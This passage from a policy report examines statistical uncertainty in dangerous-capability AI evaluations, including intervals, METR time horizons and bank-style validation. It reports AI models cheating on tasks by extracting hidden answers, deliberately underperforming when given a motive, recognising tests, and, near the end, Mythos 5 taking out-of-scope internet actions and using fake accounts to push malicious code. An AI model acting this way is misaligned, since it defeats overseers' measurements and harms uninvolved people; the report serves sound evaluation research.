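The lower end of the correct range is just below the threshold, so small changes could alter the decision. If the analyst had used 1.96 instead of 2.02, the lower end would have been 50.2%, and the rule would have required a restriction. One more success in the 200 runs would also have led to a restriction, if the spread between tasks had stayed the same. Rounding can also mislead, since an official who sees "50 to 74%" could reasonably think the whole range is at or above the threshold. The analyst should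 choose the method before seeing any results, and report the range to one decimal place when it is this close to the threshold.

The rule is also stricter than it may sound, because a two-sided 95% range leaves 2.5% on each side. The lower end clears the threshold only when the analyst can be 97.5% confident that the true rate is above it, and here the analyst can be about 97.4% confident. A minister who had asked to be 95% sure would already have enough evidence to act, and one who thought a missed danger nine times worse than a needless restriction would have needed to be only 10% sure. If the score had been 45% with the same standard error, the range would have been 33% to 57%, and the choice between the two simpler policies would have mattered even more.

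More testing would help, but the institute gets much more from new tasks than from new attempts at old ones. These are the ranges for generalised accuracy if the score stayed at 62% and the tasks varied as much as before:

| Test plan | Runs | 95% range |
|---|---|---|
| 40 tasks, five attempts each | 200 | 49.8 to 74.2% |
| 40 tasks, ten attempts each | 400 | 50.4 to 73.6% |
| 80 tasks, five attempts each | 400 | 53.5 to 70.5% |
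| 200 tasks, one attempt each | 200 | 55.2 to 68.8% |

Under the last plan, the textbook range is correct and no extra runs are needed, but somebody has to write 160 more tasks, and single attempts would not show how consistent the AI model is. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science points evaluators to power analysis, a way to calculate in advance how many tasks a conclusion will need. In this example, a range of 10 points either side would need about 56 tasks, and 5 points either side about 222, because halving the width takes four times as many tasks.

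The institute should also decide how many tasks to add before it adds any. If it recalculates the range after each new task and stops as soon as the whole range is above 50%, it is more likely to impose a restriction because of chance variation in the results.

### Mixed models and HiBayES

The calculations above reduce each task to one success rate. A generalised linear mixed model, the quantitative method that Keller and colleagues recommend trying, keeps every run and estimates the AI model's ability and each task's difficulty together. For a single AI model, its simplest form is:

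log-odds of success on a task = average ability + an adjustment for that task

Log-odds are the logarithm of the ratio of the chance of success to the chance of failure. They can take any value, so the adjustments never push a probability below 0 or above 1. The analyst usually assumes that the adjustments follow a bell curve and estimates its width from the data. A wide curve means the tasks differ greatly in difficulty.

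With data from the 22 AI models, this method gave narrower intervals for generalised accuracy than simple averages did. It also separates differences between tasks from inconsistency within them. NIST gives the example of two groups of questions on which a set of AI models scored about 83%. On word problems about small tables of data, the models were fairly consistent on each question, but some questions were much harder than others. On logic puzzles, the questions were more alike, and the models were less consistent on each one. The average score alone would not show this difference. Reviewers can also use the estimates of difficulty to find questions that may be faulty.

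This approach requires more assumptions. If the 40 hospital tasks split into easy ones and impossible ones, a bell curve describes their difficulty badly. Keller and colleagues could check the fit using 22 AI models, but an institute that tests one AI model has far less data for that check. For a single score like the 62%, the task-level standard error is easier to explain and probably good enough, provided the institute reports which accuracy it estimated.

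AISI's staff developed a related method, *HiBayES* (Luettgau, Coppock and colleagues, 2025), for more complicated tests whose data come in layers: attempts within tasks, tasks within subjects such as cyber or biology, and often several AI models on the same tasks. The method is hierarchical, so it estimates all the layers at once. It is also Bayesian, so it starts from a stated range of plausible values (the prior) and updates it with the results. They designed it partly for expensive tests of agents, where a single task can cost hundreds of dollars to run and there may be fewer than 20 data points.

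Partial pooling compensates for the small number of attempts per task by pulling each task's estimate towards the average for similar tasks. Suppose the AI model fails one of the hospital tasks in all five attempts. Those attempts alone give an estimated success rate of 0%. A simple calculation that also uses the average and spread of all 40 tasks raises the estimate to about 10%, and lowers the estimate for a task with five successes from 100% to about 94%. These figures are more believable because five attempts cannot show that the model always or never succeeds at a task.

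The result is a full set of probabilities, which an analyst can use to find the chance that the true rate is above a threshold. Luettgau and colleagues think safety frameworks need this. They give the example of a developer that sets a threshold of 25% correct answers, and ask whether a score of 24.9% could be harmless and 25.1% risky. A minister could instead restrict an AI model when the chance that its true rate is above the threshold exceeds an agreed figure. This would fit the comparison of harms better than checking whether the uncertainty range reaches the threshold.

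The agreed figure would still act as a cutoff, and the prior would be a new point of dispute. If earlier AI models had scored around 30% on such tasks, a prior based on those models would lower the estimate for the new one. The developer would probably defend that prior, and a security agency might call it complacent. The specification should therefore include the prior, and the analyst should show the result under at least one alternative. The method also needs several technical checks before anyone can trust its output. Luettgau and colleagues note that the conventional alternative, a t-test, always returns an answer, with no warning when the test does not suit the data.

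### Small samples and zeros

The usual formulas assume that averages of many results follow a bell curve. This assumption fails when there are few tasks or when the rate is close to 0 or 100%. Luettgau and colleagues give a rule of thumb of at least 20 to 30 data points in each group for conventional methods. The hospital test meets this threshold with 40 tasks, but a result for only its six hardest tasks would not.

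For independent runs with few successes, Khurdi uses exact (Clopper–Pearson) intervals, which are calculated directly from the probabilities of each possible count. Claude Opus 4.6 skipped a required approval in 5 of 32 runs (16%), which gives an exact 95% interval of about 5 to 33%. The textbook formula gives 3 to 28%, which understates how high the true rate might be.

The textbook formula fails when there are no successes. After 30 failed runs, it gives a standard error of √(0 × 1 ÷ 30) = 0, which would mean that 30 failures had proved the task impossible. The proper method is to find the highest true success rate at which 30 straight failures would still be plausible. If the true rate is *p* and the runs are independent, the chance of 30 failures is (1 − *p*)³⁰. This falls to 5% when *p* is about 9.5%, which is the one-sided 95% upper bound on the true rate. Dividing 3 by the number of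 runs gives a quick approximation of the bound. To get the bound below 1%, an institute would need 299 runs without a success.

A 9.5% success rate could be very dangerous if a criminal can easily keep trying. Clustering increases the uncertainty. If the 30 runs were five attempts at each of six tasks, and attempts at the same task always had the same outcome, the institute would have only six independent results, and the bound would rise to 39%.

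Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that when METR had AI models design new evaluations in 2026, its staff considered none of the designs useful. How strong this zero is as evidence that the models rarely produce useful designs depends on how many designs the staff scored and how much the designs differed.

### Errors that sampling formulas miss

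In 1936 the American magazine *Literary Digest* collected more than two million postal votes and predicted that Alf Landon would beat Franklin Roosevelt, who won in a landslide. With that many replies the standard error was tiny, but the prediction was wrong because of whom the magazine had asked and who chose to reply. Statistical offices call such mistakes non-sampling error. The term covers gaps in who or what a survey includes, misleading answers and faults in processing. A larger sample does not reduce any of these.

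Dangerous-capability evaluations have at least five sources of non-sampling error. One is weak elicitation, which usually makes a score too low. *LLM Falling Down, Falling Down*, a post on the blog flyingpenguin, describes a June 2026 evaluation in which AISI found that scores in software, mathematics, medicine and cyber shifted with the number of tokens and attempts the model had. The institute can estimate how much too low a score is by rerunning some tasks with a larger budget and better agent software, but this only measures the improvement from its own second try. Elicitation can also make a score too high if evaluators tune their prompts on the test's own tasks.

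Contamination, where test tasks appear in the training data, makes a score too high. Comparing scores on old and newly written tasks can reveal it, but the comparison has its own sampling error. With 40 old tasks and 20 new ones that vary as much as those in the example, the difference would be uncertain by about 20 points either way. A five-point gap would be too small to detect, so the estimate of contamination's effect has to be based partly on judgement about who could have seen the tasks.

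The institute can make a simple correction for grader error. Suppose staff check 50 runs marked as successes and 50 marked as failures, and find that two of the successes were failures and one of the failures was a success. The corrected score is 0.62 × 0.96 + 0.38 × 0.02, or about 60%. Checking only the runs marked as successes would miss the successes wrongly marked as failures, which make an AI model look weaker.

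When an AI model cheats, evaluators have to choose how to score the attempt. If 8 of the 124 successes were cheats, counting them as failures would give a success rate of 58%, dropping them would give 60%, and accepting them would give 62%. Counting cheats as failures can make the score too low, because a model that took a shortcut might have been able to do the task honestly.

The last source, unrepresentative tasks, can push a score either way. The range of 50 to 74% is calculated as if the 40 tasks were drawn at random from all hospital intrusions, but staff wrote the tasks they could think of and build. Staff could ask hospital security teams to rate how typical each task is, then recalculate without the least typical ones.

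An analyst can keep these estimates in a short table beside the interval. The sizes below are invented to go with the example.

| Source of error | Effect on the 62% | Basis for the estimate | Where the true rate may lie |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak elicitation | Too low | A rerun of ten tasks with a larger budget | 0 to 8 points higher |
| Contamination | Too high | Judgement, since nobody has published the tasks | 0 to 5 points lower |
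| Grader error | Slightly too high | A hand check of 100 runs | About 2 points lower |
| Cheating | Too high | The score under three rules | 2 to 4 points lower |
| Unrepresentative tasks | Unclear | Ratings from hospital security staff | Up to 5 points either way |

The institute should not simply add these errors up, because the false successes that staff find by hand may be the same runs that the search for cheating picks out, and all five errors are unlikely to be at their largest together. It should instead check which of them could change the decision. The downward corrections would leave the range on both sides of 50%, so the minister would still order identity checks. The rule would require no action only if the upper end fell from 74% to below 50%, and all the downward corrections together come to 16 points. But an upward correction of half a point would lift the lower end over the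 threshold and trigger the restriction. The institute should therefore spend its remaining time on elicitation rather than on the other four problems in the table.

### METR's time horizons

METR's estimates are among the best-known AI evaluation results with published intervals. They also show how quickly sampling error and other errors become entangled. For a task that takes a human time *t*, METR models the chance of success as:

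1 ÷ (1 + (*t* ÷ *h*)^β)

Here *h* is the 50% time horizon and β sets how steeply the chance of success falls as tasks get longer. When *t* equals *h*, that chance is 1 ÷ (1 + 1), or 50%.

METR calculates the interval with a hierarchical bootstrap. Its test suite has about 230 tasks in some 80 families of similar tasks. The bootstrap draws families at random, allowing repeats, then tasks within those families, then attempts within those tasks, and recalculates *h*. After many draws, the middle 95% of the *h* values form the interval. Because a whole family can be left out or drawn more than once, the method accounts for clustering, much as the task-level standard error does.

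The intervals are wide. Claude Opus 4.6 had an estimated horizon of about 12 hours, with a 95% interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. Cotra (2026), who works at METR, explains in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that the model could do nearly everything in the test, so few hard tasks were left to show where its ability ended. David Rein, also at METR, wrote, "When we say the measurement is extremely noisy, we really mean it" (quoted in the newsletter Understanding AI).

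Adding tasks does help narrow the interval. In January 2026, METR (2026) expanded its collection from 170 to 228 tasks and increased the number of tasks of eight hours or longer from 14 to 31. The upper end of the interval for an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.5, fell from 4.4 to 2.3 times the estimate.

In June 2026 METR tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and ran into an error that more tasks would not have cured. The AI model cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with its standard agent software. In one task it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. METR (2026) reported the result under three scoring rules:

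| Treatment of cheating | 50% time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Counts as failure (METR's standard rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Dropped from the data | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Counts as success | More than 270 hours | None reported |

An official who saw only the first row would think the true value was very likely below 40 hours. Changing the scoring rule moves the estimate much further than that, and METR said it considered none of the three figures robust. METR relied instead on other benchmark scores and the long-term trend to conclude that the AI model was not far ahead of its rivals. Its regular results page, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, had warned since May that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its existing tasks.

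METR responded with a new set of tests. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), an update published on 20 November, adds in its full title that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure". According to Newsroom America, the update includes tasks that would take humans far longer than those in the original collection, and more open-ended tasks, where AI models were weaker than at coding. The new tasks should make it easier to find where strong AI models fail, but success on an open-ended task is harder to score, so grader error may replace some of the sampling error.

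METR's March review of Opus 4.6 also comes close to providing the error table that the hospital test needs. It lists the main sources of uncertainty, with the direction and rough size of each. Fitting other reasonable curves lowered the 50% horizon of recent AI models by up to 35%. Correcting for noise in the human completion times might lower the leading models' horizons by about 30%, though METR could not rule out anything from no reduction to a 60% reduction. This noise can inflate horizons because the tasks with the longest recorded times are disproportionately those with overestimated times.

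The review also found that better results on easy tasks can lower a model's estimated horizon. When METR treated Opus 4.6 as having passed every task shorter than 15 minutes, its estimated horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, because the fitted curve became steeper and its midpoint moved towards shorter tasks. An interval calculated from the same curve would not reveal this problem. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, replaced the fixed relationship between task length and difficulty with a flexible one and found that tasks that take humans 30 minutes are barely harder for AI models than tasks that take 2 minutes. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

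### Whether an interval can mislead

These cases support a serious objection to publishing intervals at all. If the largest errors are systematic, a precise-looking range of 50 to 74% could persuade a minister that statisticians have dealt with all the uncertainty when they have dealt with only part of it. METR, for example, treats human completion times as exactly known. In *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) found that allowing for random error in these times widened the intervals by only 14%, but that a systematic error as large as the typical difference between people would move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

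The objection holds for some results but not others. For Opus 4.6, METR found that most reasonable changes to its analysis left the estimate inside the published interval. METR considers the choice of tasks the largest source of uncertainty, and the interval covers it. For GPT-5.6 Sol, the uncertainty covered by the interval was the smaller problem. Telling these cases apart required calculating both the error the interval covers and the error it leaves out.

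A bare 62% looks more precise than 50 to 74% and hides the one kind of uncertainty that an analyst can calculate reliably, so leaving out the interval does not make a result more honest. The interval also shows the minimum uncertainty. If sampling error alone leaves it unclear whether a result crosses the threshold, considering further errors will not usually settle the question. The analyst should report the interval with a short statement of what it covers, such as "this range reflects the choice of tasks and variation between attempts, but not cheating or weak elicitation". When systematic errors are so large that the interval would only distract, the analyst should say that there is no robust estimate, as METR did for GPT-5.6 Sol.

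Systematic errors can affect estimates of growth less than they affect estimates of a single AI model's horizon. If human times are all too long by the same factor, every AI model's horizon is too long by that factor, and the rate of growth stays the same. ErnestScribbler found that the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation of the analysis. The online essay *(Updated) METR’s data can’t distinguish between trajectories* estimates a doubling time of about 4.3 months, close to METR's own figure, even though it argues that METR's horizons ignore large differences in difficulty between tasks of the same length. The evidence is therefore more reliable for a policy that depends on how fast capabilities are growing than for one that depends on whether an AI model has reached a 12-hour horizon.

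The errors cancel only if they affect all AI models alike. Errors from cheating don't cancel, because GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more than others. ErnestScribbler also points out that METR may have recruited stronger people to time the harder tasks, which could bias even the doubling time. Changing the tasks can also distort the comparison. *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem* (Costa, 2026) compared seven AI models that METR had measured with both its old and its new task collection. On a logarithmic scale, differences between models were about 1.2 times as large in the new results as in the old ones (95% interval 1.02 to 1.39). Some apparent acceleration could therefore come from the switch between collections.

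Costa also warns against treating a large number of results as independent confirmation. Of the 71 measurements in Costa's records, 52 came from METR's programme, which used shared tasks and scoring methods. If those methods contain an error, the 52 results can agree closely and all be wrong in the same direction.

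## Independent validation and comparison with real outcomes

Someone outside a testing programme can find an error that all its results share by examining the method or by comparing the results with what later happens. Bank validators do both. AI evaluators could copy most of the validators' methods, but they have far fewer real outcomes to compare their results with.

### What bank validators look at

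The Federal Reserve divides validation into conceptual soundness, outcomes analysis and ongoing monitoring. To check conceptual soundness, validators assess whether a quantitative model's design makes sense by reviewing its assumptions, its data, its developers' judgements and the tests they ran while building it. In the invented cyber test, a validator would start with the seven assumptions that lead from the minister's fear to a restriction. The institute would have to justify choosing its 40 tasks and leaving out other kinds.

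Outcomes analysis compares a quantitative model's outputs with what actually happened. When a model's design relies heavily on expert judgement, this comparison helps to show how good that judgement was. AI evaluations also rely heavily on judgement. For example, the minister's 50% threshold is a judgement, and so is the claim that the tasks resemble real hospital networks.

Ongoing monitoring checks whether a bank's quantitative model still works as products, customers and markets change. If it doesn't, the bank can correct the output by hand, or adjust or rebuild the model. For the cyber test, monitoring would track updates to the AI model, new tools that criminals attach to it and better defences at hospitals. The institute could rerun its 40 tasks every month. With the same tasks, a change of about 7 points would be distinguishable from chance (1.96 × √2 × 2.4). With 40 new tasks, the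 change would have to be about 17 points (2 × √2 × 6.0), but new tasks could reveal that the old ones were unusually easy or hard.

In *AI Governance for Institutional Readiness in Finance*, Aldridge and Krawciw (2026) argue that bank-style validation assumes a system stays stable between reviews. In their hypothetical case, a hedge fund licenses part of its trading system from a vendor, who then upgrades it. The fund's returns shift, but no alert goes off because no single component has failed. A government that relies on a six-month-old score for an AI model hosted on a company's servers has the same problem.

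That government also depends on a vendor for most of what it knows about the product. *Model Risk Management for Generative AI In Financial Institutions* (Bhattacharyya, Yu and colleagues, 2025), written by Wells Fargo staff under the older American guidance, SR 11-7, describes how a bank can validate a language model whose developer shares few details. The bank's validators review published research on the model, compare it with alternatives, run their own tests, and check that the version in use behaves like the version the bank tested. The minister would need that last check too, because a restriction applies to the version customers buy, and the institute may have tested an earlier one. None of these steps requires the vendor's code, but although they can show that a product fails, they often can't show why.

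### How banks back-test

The best-known form of outcomes analysis is a rule that the Basel Committee, an international group of bank supervisors, issued in 1996. Each day, a bank estimates the trading loss that it should exceed on only one day in 100, then compares that estimate with what it actually lost. If the estimates are accurate, losses should exceed them on two or three of the roughly 250 trading days in a year.

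Supervisors put banks with up to four failures in a green zone, those with five to nine in a yellow zone and those with ten or more in a red zone. Under the original rule, a bank in the green zone held capital of at least three times its estimated loss. The multiple rose with each failure in the yellow zone and reached four in the red. If failures on different days are independent, the chance of landing in each zone is:

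| How often losses really exceed the estimate | Green | Yellow | Red |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 day in 100, as the bank says | 89% | 11% | 0.03% |
| 2 days in 100 | 44% | 53% | 3% |
| 3 days in 100 | 13% | 65% | 22% |

The rule almost never puts an accurate bank in the red zone. But even with a year of daily data, a bank whose losses exceed its estimates twice as often as they should has a 44% chance of staying in the green zone.

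### What an evaluation could be compared with

To copy the Basel rule, an institute would need many predictions that it could soon check. Predictions of its own later test scores are the easiest to make. If it scores the AI model at 62% and predicts the score on 40 new tasks, the prediction needs a margin of about 17 points, because the new score also has sampling error. A new score of 40% would suggest a problem, but 47% would not show that the first score was wrong, even though 47% and 62% are on different sides of the minister's threshold.

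Suppose the institute made 20 such predictions a year, each with a 95% range. It would expect one miss, and could treat three or more as a warning. If the ranges did contain the result 95% of the time, it would get a false warning in about 8% of years. If they contained it only 80% of the time, it would get no warning in about 21% of years. Any institute could start this check now at little cost. The check tests whether the institute's scores are consistent with one another, but provides little evidence about what happens in hospitals.

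Later discoveries about the same AI model are another source of evidence on an evaluation's accuracy. If an institute reports that a model cannot do something and an outside researcher gets it to do so a month later, the evaluation failed, usually because of poor elicitation. A record of such discoveries would be skewed towards underestimates of ability, because people announce new abilities but seldom announce that they could not reproduce an old one.

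Hospitals also hire security firms to try to break into their networks. If the AI model took part in 30 of these exercises, the institute could compare its success rate with the 62% from the test. Allowing for sampling error in both figures, the gap would have to be at least 21 points to be meaningful, so 12 successes or fewer would suggest that the test overstates the model's success rate on real networks. These exercises would be slow to arrange and would need strict limits on what the model could access.

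Incident data come from real events, but the number of incidents found depends on how thoroughly people search. In July 2026 Anthropic searched about 141,000 transcripts of cyber evaluations and found three incidents in which its AI models had broken into other organisations' real systems. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that the search missed a set of transcripts. Staff noticed the omission in August while gathering files to share with METR, and the missed transcripts contained a fourth incident, from January. Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts, had an AI model review the 9.2 million that looked suspicious, and found nothing else as serious.

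The known total rose by a third because an outside reviewer asked for files. Counts of real attacks are probably much less complete, because criminals do not keep transcripts that reviewers can request. These counts also rarely show whether an attacker would have failed without AI, which is what the minister wants to know.

### Trials of people using AI models

Uplift trials, which compare how people perform with and without an AI model, come closer to answering that question, though they have to use a safe substitute for the dangerous task. Four trials reported in 2025 and early 2026 show how much their results vary. Anthropic ran one before it released Claude Opus 4, and METR ran one with programmers. Active Site, a biosecurity research group, ran the 153-person laboratory trial that CSIS cites. The data company Scale AI worked with SecureBio on a trial of written biology tasks.

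| Trial | Design | Result | Uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, 2025 | Groups of 8 to 10 people had up to two days to plan how to acquire a biological weapon | Average score of 63% with Opus 4 and 25% with only the internet, or 2.5 times as high | 13 points either side of each average |
| METR, 2025 | 16 experienced programmers did 246 tasks on their own projects, with AI allowed on a random half or so | Tasks took 19% longer with AI | 2 to 39% longer |
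| Active Site, 2026 | 153 novices spent eight weeks on laboratory tasks that stand for steps in making a virus | 5.2% completed the core tasks with AI and 6.6% without | *P* = 0.76, so no significant difference |
| Scale AI and SecureBio, 2026 | Novices worked on eight sets of biology problems, for up to 13 hours on the hardest | 4.2 times as accurate with AI | 2.6 to 6.9 times |

Anthropic had decided in advance that an increase of up to 2.8 times would keep the risk acceptable and that one of 5 times or more would add significant risk. The result was 2.5 times, but at the extremes of the margins, it could be as low as 1.3 (50 ÷ 38) or as high as 6.3 (76 ÷ 12). With 8 to 10 people in each group, the trial could not show whether the increase from the AI model was above or below either threshold.

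The laboratory trial was much larger, but only nine people completed the core tasks, four with AI and five without. This result is consistent with anything from AI lowering the completion rate by about 9 points to raising it by about 6. Results for single steps were a little more informative. In the cell culture task, 69% succeeded with AI and 55% without. When the researchers pooled all the steps, they estimated that AI made success on a typical step 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. "No significant effect" is therefore a fair summary of the main result, but an official would be wrong to conclude from it that AI had no effect.

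Benchmark scores predicted some of these outcomes better than others. By the time the laboratory trial began in June 2025, OpenAI's o3 model had scored about 44% on the Virology Capabilities Test, twice the experts' average. Novices with AI help did far better at written problems and at writing protocols for recovering a virus, but the benefit was small or absent in laboratory work. Scale AI's trial also found that AI models working alone often beat the novices using them. This is a reason to doubt the hospital example's assumption that a novice with the AI model does about as well as the model alone.

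People's impressions were also a poor guide. METR's programmers expected AI to make them 24% faster, and afterwards still believed it had made them 20% faster. When METR repeated the trial with newer tools, programmers from the original group took about 18% less time with AI, with an interval from 38% less to 9% more. METR did not trust that figure because many programmers now held back tasks they didn't want to do without AI, which made it hard to recruit the control group that the method depends on.

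Four trials with different tasks and different AI models cannot establish how a benchmark score translates into help for people. A better test would use the same trial to compare several models with widely spaced scores. Anthropic partly did this by including a group with the weaker Claude Sonnet 4. That group averaged 42%, between the other two groups, as the model's benchmark scores would suggest. Trials also go out of date. The laboratory trial ended in August 2025, and developers had released stronger models by the time its results appeared in February 2026.

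### Harms too rare to count

None of these comparisons includes an actual catastrophe, and nobody can wait for one to test the estimates. If one analyst puts the yearly chance of a catastrophic AI-assisted attack at 1% and another puts it at 5%, ten years without an attack would have a probability of about 90% under the first estimate and about 60% under the second. A decade without an attack would therefore favour the lower estimate only slightly, and the AI models would be long obsolete by then. At one observation a year, collecting the 250 used in the Basel test would take 250 years.

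Policy also changes the outcome. If the minister restricts the AI model and no hospital is attacked, the restriction may have worked or may have been unnecessary. Validators can still compare predictions with smaller, more frequent events on the same route to harm, such as intrusions with stolen passwords. They would then be assuming that accuracy on those events carries over to a catastrophe, and that assumption belongs in the assumptions log.

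### AI models that recognise a test

A bank's quantitative model does the same calculation for a validator as for a trader, but an AI model may behave differently if it detects signs of a test, such as an oddly tidy computer network or a task that resembles an exam. Software in Volkswagen's diesel cars similarly recognised the laboratory emissions test and cut pollution while it lasted. Researchers began to uncover this by measuring the exhaust on the road.

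Recognising a test distorts the result only if it changes what the AI model does. The direction of the error depends on how the model interprets the situation. If it concludes that its targets are simulated, it may attack more freely than it would in real use, so the test exaggerates the danger. If it concludes that somebody is checking its conduct, it may behave unusually well. If it has a reason to look weak, it could fail on purpose, which would make a dangerous-capability score too low.

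In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (2026), Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues at AISI gave eight AI models 100 simulated hacking challenges and read the models' reasoning. GPT-6 Astra correctly stated in 89% of runs that its tool results were made up. GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 24% of runs, and the other six models each did so in fewer than 10%. The researchers excluded Astra from a separate set of experiments because it recognised simulations too often for them to trust the results.

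Whether a model appears to recognise a test also depends on how researchers check. In only 2% of runs, Claude Mythos 5's reasoning raised the possibility that its conduct was being tested. When asked afterwards what the exercise was for, it identified that purpose 45% of the time, so the lack of such comments in its reasoning was poor evidence that it could not tell. According to the Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic's Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk*, Anthropic found that in about 29% of transcripts from its main behavioural tests, an earlier model, Mythos Preview, considered that it might be in a test. The share was higher in scenarios about resisting shutdown.

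There is much less evidence of deliberate underperformance. In December 2024 the testing organisation Apollo Research let AI models find a document saying that a high arithmetic score would lead to the removal of their arithmetic skills. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's score fell from 99% to 34%. This shows that an AI model can deliberately underperform when researchers supply a motive, but not how often it happens in ordinary tests. That frequency would be hard to measure, since an AI model that hid its ability well would look weak. In its August 2026 Risk Report, Anthropic argues that its AI models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, but acknowledges that these capabilities may be stronger than it believes, and that its models may recognise tests more often than it believes.

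Banks have no routine check for a model that scores below its real ability, so AI evaluators need their own. They can read an AI model's reasoning, which sometimes shows whether a low score reflects a refusal or weak effort rather than a real limit. They can also train the model on similar tasks to see whether its score rises sharply, or look for signs of deception in its internal calculations. Outside evaluators can do these things only if the developer allows it.

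### Who could validate

Effective challenge, the critical review that bank regulators expect, requires expertise, independence and enough standing to get things changed. The hospital test would need expertise from someone who understands statistics and someone who has broken into networks. A reviewer who meets only two of these conditions may achieve very little. For example, an outside professor with no stake in the result might spot that the 40 tasks are too easy but be unable to stop a press release.

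| Validator | Expertise | Independence | Standing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Another team in the same institute | Strong, and it knows the tools | Free of the analyst's stake in the work, but it shares the same managers and habits | Strong if the approver must answer its objections |
| A second government institute | Strong | Separate managers, though perhaps shared tasks and methods | No power over the first institute, but ministers would notice a disagreement |
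| A paid third party | Strong in its own field | Weaker if the developer pays or controls access | Whatever the contract gives it |

The Federal Reserve says that the quality of validation depends on how rigorous the review is rather than on where the reviewers sit in the organisation. This favours reviewers who work alongside the evaluators, because they can quickly see every transcript. But they would probably have learned the same methods as the evaluators and might make the same mistakes.

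A second institute can bring different working habits to an evaluation, but only if it has access to the AI model. Jones (2026) reported in *Anthropic did not submit Mythos 5.1 to UK AI Security Institute* that Anthropic released the model without submitting it to AISI, the first time it had bypassed the institute. If validation depends on a developer's goodwill, the developer can withhold a model when it expects bad results, though there is no evidence that this was Anthropic's reason.

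Paid third parties have the same difficulty, and often an incentive to please their client. Developers see the role of these assessors as partly supportive. A Frontier Model Forum report (2025) says that outside assessments may, "in appropriate contexts", help to confirm safety claims, add independence and supplement expertise. It largely lets the companies decide which contexts are appropriate.

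The AI Evaluator Forum, a group of independent testing organisations, has written a standard called AEF-1 that sets minimum conditions for outside evaluations. SecureBio, which helped draft it, describes how it applies the standard's five requirements. It asks for access to versions of an AI model without safety filters, and says publicly if its access was inadequate. To limit conflicts of interest, it discloses its funding and never accepts money that depends on the result. It keeps control of its methods and conclusions, and reports its settings and how much time it had. To protect sensitive information, it removes hazardous details and trade secrets, but it does not let developers delete findings for being unfavourable.

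SecureBio regularly compares scores on its sealed tasks with scores on the rest. It gives developers only overall scores so that they cannot train for particular tasks, but this practice conflicts with the case for releasing every individual response.

AEF-1 deals mainly with independence and the conditions for good work. It cannot give an evaluator standing, but a government could by requiring a written answer to each of the validator's objections before anyone uses the result.

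### How much access and how much assurance

Officials often hear that an AI model has had "external testing", which could mean an afternoon spent prompting a chatbot or a month spent examining its internal workings. Two proposals from January 2026 would make the phrase more precise. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie et al., 2026) defines three levels of access an evaluator can receive, AL1 to AL3. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler et al., 2026) defines four AI Assurance Levels, AAL-1 to AAL-4, which describe how much confidence an audit of a company can support.

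| Level | Meaning | Suggested use or current status |
|---|---|---|
| AL1 | Evaluators put questions to the AI model and see its outputs, with minimal information about it | Minor updates and low-risk AI models |
| AL2 | They also see some internal data, such as the probability of each word, and get substantial information | Releases with a significant jump in ability |
| AL3 | They can examine and retrain the whole AI model, with comprehensive information | Step changes in ability, or release decisions that depend on the result |
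| AAL-1 | Auditors rely heavily on what the company tells them and mostly assess one system | The best of current practice, and a baseline for all frontier AI |
| AAL-2 | They see more private information, trust fewer company statements and look at the company as a whole | A near-term goal for the leading companies |
| AAL-3 | They take still less on trust | Not yet feasible |
| AAL-4 | They can rule out significant deception by the company | Not yet feasible |

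The minister's restriction depends directly on the result, so it calls for AL3 on Charnock and colleagues' scale. Actual evaluations have fallen far short of that. Charnock and colleagues note that AISI and Apollo Research each had less than a week to test Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 2025, while their paper considers periods of more than 20 working days. Deep access helps evaluators find hidden abilities and gives them time to discover that an alarming score was a mistake. It also creates a risk of leaks and requires company staff to supervise the visitors. Charnock and colleagues think that secure rooms, temporary accounts and confidentiality agreements, which other industries already use, could probably limit the leaks. Because these safeguards also take up staff time, they suggest that companies follow common standards, which would shorten negotiations, and appoint one person to coordinate each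 evaluation.

How much an auditor benefits from more access depends on the task. Goyal and colleagues trained small neural networks to act as auditors and varied how much each could see, how many questions it could ask and how much computing power it had. Extra questions and computing power helped more than access in measuring unfairness between groups. Access was decisive in catching a developer who passed off the answer to one question as the answer to another. In detecting lies by four language models, most of the benefit came from the first layer of internal calculations that the auditor could see. Further layers did not always help when the lies were of a kind absent from its training.

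A validator who wants to recheck the 62% may therefore gain more from new tasks and a bigger computing budget than from access to the AI model's internal workings. But a validator who suspects that the model underperformed deliberately probably needs that access. Goyal and colleagues did not test for deliberate underperformance, and the closest of their three tasks is lie detection.

Charnock and colleagues believe that their access levels match the grades of "appropriate" access that the EU's Code of Practice leaves undefined. The assurance levels have no such link to law, but they are still useful to a commissioner as a warning that, if AAL-4 is out of reach, no audit available today can rule out the possibility that a company has seriously misled its auditors. Brundage and colleagues also want audit findings to lapse automatically once the key assumptions behind them no longer hold, a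 stricter version of the expiry date in the hospital specification.

### Two analyses of one incident

Two organisations examined the same records after AISI's own tests went wrong in late July 2026. UK AISI's *Incident Report* explains that AISI had deliberately run the tests with open internet access and some safety filters off. Seven AI models made 122 attempts at challenges in simulated networks. In ten of those attempts, models took a total of 19 actions on the real internet that were outside the permitted scope, 17 of them by Mythos 5, according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026). In the worst case, Mythos 5 sent malicious code to a software developer who had nothing to do with the test, then used fake accounts to press for its approval. Nobody approved the code, and AISI found no real harm.

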